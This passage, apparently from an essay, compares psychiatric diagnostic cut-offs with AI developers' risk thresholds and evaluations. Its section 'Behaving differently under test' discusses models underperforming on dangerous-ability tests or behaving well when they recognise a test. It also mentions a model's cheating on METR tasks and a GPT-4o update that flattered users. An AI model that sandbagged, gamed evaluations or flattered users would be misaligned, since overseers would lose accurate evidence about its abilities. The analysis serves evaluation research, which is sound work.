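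This weakens Righetti's otherwise useful rule, reported in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), that failing a test of dangerous abilities is better evidence than passing one. A low score on the PHQ-9 is similarly better evidence than a high one. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, about 98% of those who score below 10 are not depressed, but only 39% of those who score 10 or more are depressed. Both comparisons assume that the person answered honestly and the model used its full abilities.

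### Adjusting the record to fit the verdict

The evidence for this claim is much better in psychiatry. Psychologists who read about the same fictitious clients were more likely to give a diagnosis when an insurer was paying. Dutch institutions told reporters that they recorded burn-out as something else.

The evidence on AI shows that developers have a motive and an opportunity to change a result, but it falls well short of showing that any of them did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer was adapting to new evidence or lowering its standards. Anthropic rewrote CB-2 shortly before the Mythos 5 verdict, which raises the same doubt, although Anthropic did give a reason.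 Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds might tempt developers to produce artificially low estimates.

Researchers could test the suspicion cheaply by adapting the earlier experiment, using AI evaluators instead of psychologists. They would give all the evaluators the same results for a fictitious model but tell only half of them that a positive verdict would delay its release. If that half gave fewer positive verdicts than the other, the consequences must have influenced them. Evaluators could also face pressure to give a positive verdict, since a developer that sells security tools may welcome a high cybersecurity rating.

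### How much evidence supports a cut-off

A developer can test one model far more often than a doctor can test one patient. OpenAI, for example, ran Astra through more than 54,000 simulated programming tasks. In that narrow sense, AI measurements can be more precise than psychiatric ones.

But precision alone doesn't show where a cut-off belongs. Researchers also need to know what happened to people on either side of it. For depression, they have diagnostic interviews with 44,503 people and drug-trial records for 73,388 patients. For AI, the outcome may be a catastrophe that nobody has yet observed. Suppose a developer has released six models it judged to be below a threshold, and none has caused a disaster. By the same calculation as for a clean test record, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster is below about 39% per model. Even this assumes that the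 six models were alike and that the seventh will resemble them.

Koessler and colleagues report that American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries developed their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents. They doubt that AI developers can rely on learning this way, because some possible harms would be irreversible or global.

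### The developer as judge

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most developers could improve considerably by adopting practices that others already use. The gap was widest for governance, which includes independent oversight. At least half of the frameworks scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

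These scores measure what the companies promised in writing, which may be better or worse than what they do. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. The researchers acknowledge that low scores are partly to be expected in a young field.

Therapists and AI developers can both have a financial interest in the verdict. An American therapist may get paid only if she gives a diagnosis, but the insurer can ask for her notes. In Joseph Smith's case, each side had its own expert, and the judge worked for neither side. By contrast, an AI developer typically gives the verdict on a model it built, using tests and a threshold it chose. Outside evaluators such as METR see only what the developer agrees to show them.

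### Retraining, scale and recall

A developer can train a model further after a bad result, but a psychiatrist cannot change a patient so directly. OpenAI hopes to train the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra further, and a later version may behave better.

Repeatedly retraining and retesting a model also makes it more likely that an unsafe version will pass by chance. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time. If a developer tests ten unsafe versions and the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The real chance is probably lower because successive versions of the same model have much in common, but counting only the passing result has the same flaw as counting only a prisoner's highest IQ score. A developer should therefore report how many versions it tested as well as the result for the one it released.

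A verdict on a model can also go out of date. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) contrasts AI systems with drugs and aircraft because developers often update a system after approval, and the new version may behave quite differently. A patient's condition changes too, but that affects one person's diagnosis, while a model update can reach millions of people overnight.

The difference in scale matters even when the average harm is the same. Suppose doctors make 10,000 independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of harming a patient. On average, 100 patients are harmed, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. If a developer makes one decision with a 1% chance of harming all 10,000 users, the average is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000. In this respect, releasing a model is more like approving a drug or publishing a new edition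 of the DSM than diagnosing a patient.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed false statements, and withdrew it within days (Jeong, 2026, *M-CARE*). But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so the case for strict testing is stronger before publishing weights than before a release the developer can reverse.

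The people an AI model puts at risk are often not its users. Koessler and colleagues mention consent as one possible condition for accepting a risk. A depressed patient can decide whether a drug's side effects are worth it, but people who might catch an engineered virus have no say in the release of the model that helped make it.

### Behaving differently under test

A prisoner facing execution has a reason to do badly on an IQ test, and a patient who wants to leave hospital has a reason to hide symptoms. Similarly, models may underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, or behave well because they recognise a test of misbehaviour.

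Courts can look for evidence from before the person had a motive, such as Smith's school scores, which he got long before the murder. The nearest equivalent for a model might be a copy saved early in training, before it learned to recognise tests, but that copy would also be less capable. Testers have an advantage over psychologists because they can run the same model through two versions of a task that differ only in how much they look like a test, and the model starts the second with no memory of the first. But a psychologist usually has a fair idea of what a prisoner wants, while a tester may not know whether a change in a model's behaviour reflects anything like an intention.

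Words such as "feigning" therefore need care. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) sets criteria for claiming that a model's state corresponds to a human psychiatric process. Researchers must have evidence of what caused the state, rule out other explanations, and say which account of the human process it matches. Studies rarely meet these criteria. Researchers often induce a state in a language model with a story, an instruction or a character to play, then score the model on a clinical questionnaire. A high score may show only that the model followed the text. The comparison with prisoners helps testers decide what evidence to look for, but it doesn't show that a model hides things for the same reasons a prisoner does.

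### Published comparisons with psychiatry

Writers on AI have borrowed from psychiatry mainly to name what goes wrong with models. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) proposed catalogues of AI disorders modelled on the DSM. Jeong's M-CARE adapts the medical case report into a format with 13 standard sections and sorts 20 cases into five groups by cause. Two models that both invent facts, for example, need different remedies if one was trained on data containing errors and the other was instructed to answer even when its confidence is low.

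The evidence for these groups is still thin. Only one of the 20 cases is a controlled experiment, and nobody has independently replicated any of them. In the experiment, instructions overrode a model's cooperative habits to very different degrees, from 0.75 on Jeong's index in a trust game to 0.10 in chess. Jeong names this as a condition, "Shell-Induced Behavioral Override", but the figures appear to vary along a dimension, so anyone who wants to say whether a model has the condition needs a cut-off. *Model Medicine* (2026), the first paper in Jeong's series, also distinguishes observations in controlled experiments from those in real use. That distinction matters more if models can tell when they are being tested.

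Two other works are closer to the subject of thresholds. Engin and Hand cite psychiatric diagnosis as a precedent for building the categories of AI regulation on underlying dimensions, and mention that changes to the diagnostic threshold for autism in 1987 and 1994 affected how many people got the diagnosis. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites the same precedent in one sentence. The more specific parallels drawn here, such as the one between an IQ score of 71 and a model that tests cannot clear, or between relabelled burn-out and a rewritten weapons threshold, do not come from published comparisons and rest only on the evidence for each case separately.

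### Who should turn a measurement into a verdict?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the person who measures something should also give the verdict. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" means "in the role of"), Rudner (1953) argued that scientists cannot avoid giving verdicts. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

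Choosing a confidence level is one such decision. After 1,000 tests without misbehaviour, the upper bound on its rate is 0.3% at 95% confidence but about 0.46% at 99%, and the tests don't determine which level is appropriate.

Jeffrey used the vaccine example to answer Rudner. He argued that a scientist can't accept or reject "this batch is free of live virus" in a way that suits both the doctor and the vet, so she should report the probability and let each of them decide. Rudner had foreseen this reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and must have judged the evidence for that strong enough. Jeffrey answered that she need not accept this hypothesis either. He conceded that his view had serious difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of probability, it would be hard to put into practice, and it didn't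 resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

Later philosophers have found value judgements earlier in the process. Heather Douglas used the example of pathologists examining tissue from rats exposed to dioxin. Dioxin looks more dangerous if they count every doubtful slide as cancer than if they count none, so the probability that reaches the regulator already depends on their choices. METR had the same difficulty deciding how to count cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that the scientist should count the doubtful cases both ways and report both results. METR did roughly that, but its estimates ran from 11 hours to more than 270, so readers still had to judge what to make of them.

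Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics had found real faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, arguing that they have to make value judgements for practical reasons. Any evaluator who must describe a risk as either "low" or "very low" also has to make such a judgement, because rounding up and rounding down have different consequences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Rudner's argument to machine learning, using the example of a contest to predict people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding from the scores that such outcomes are unpredictable could make policy less effective, while wrongly concluding that they are predictable could lead governments to trust algorithms too much.

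Jeffrey's division of labour seems right when the evaluator has a reliable probability and several people have different uses for it. A doctor who knows that a patient has a 39% chance of being depressed can weigh self-help and a drug separately. The division works less well for biological weapons, where any probability would be partly guesswork and the developer would probably interpret it in its own favour.

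Even there, an evaluator could give a range, and whoever decides could publish the probability at which they would act. If an evaluator put the chance of serious danger between 1% and 10%, and the developer had said it would add safeguards above 2%, outsiders could see that most of the range was above the developer's threshold and could dispute either the estimate or the threshold. This would partly meet Rudner's own demand that scientists be precise about their value judgements. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. If regulators decided, evaluators would also not have to make a judgement for everyone else that their expertise doesn't qualify them to make.

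### Fixed thresholds or case-by-case judgement

A threshold fixed in advance makes it harder for people to talk themselves into a convenient answer. Koessler and colleagues give this as a reason for risk thresholds, and add that thresholds help ensure that companies act on their test results. In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic says its earlier policy led it to build better filters, though this is the company's own account. The same post shows how such a commitment can fail. According to the research organisation RAND, one of the highest security standards that a company might need is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose and openly weakened the promise instead.

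Fixed thresholds also let outsiders check whether a company has kept its commitments, but only if the threshold refers to something observable. All twelve frameworks in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most companies also said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and commitments worded this way are hard to break.

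Coordination is probably the strongest argument for a common line. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first. But similar policies don't produce comparable verdicts, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists consistency between developers' criteria as an unsolved problem. Several companies measure risk partly against their competitors. If each allows itself to be as risky as the riskiest of the others, one company's lapse can lower everyone's standard. The EU's computing line is crude, but it has the advantage of being a number set in law, which a company's lapse doesn't change.

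The main argument for case-by-case judgement is that a model's danger depends on how people use it. Engin and Hand point out that the same language model needs much closer oversight when helping with medical diagnosis than when helping someone write a story. They want regulators to measure systems along several dimensions and move the thresholds as evidence accumulates, much as banks tighten lending criteria in a recession. The analogy is weaker for AI developers, because a bank that lends too freely loses its own money, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

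Engin and Hand themselves warn that thresholds can move too often, leaving companies unsure what the rules are. WHO took 15 years to lower its threshold for hypertension. Anthropic rewrote CB-2 three months after version 3.0 took effect. AI changes much faster than blood pressure does, which justifies some of that difference, but outsiders can't easily hold a company to a threshold that moves every few months.

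Careful argument about each case also has weaknesses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and that safety cases lose value when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. It therefore leaves open whether they suit frontier AI. For now, risk estimates are no more dependable than safety cases.

A fixed threshold makes most sense where the verdict only triggers further work, such as testing a model, reporting on it or protecting its weights. A mistake there either causes some unnecessary work or misses a model that a regulator can designate anyway. A wrong decision to release a model, and especially to publish its weights, can do far more damage, and no current measurement is good enough to be the only basis for that decision. A developer who relies on judgement can still say before testing begins which results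 would stop the release.
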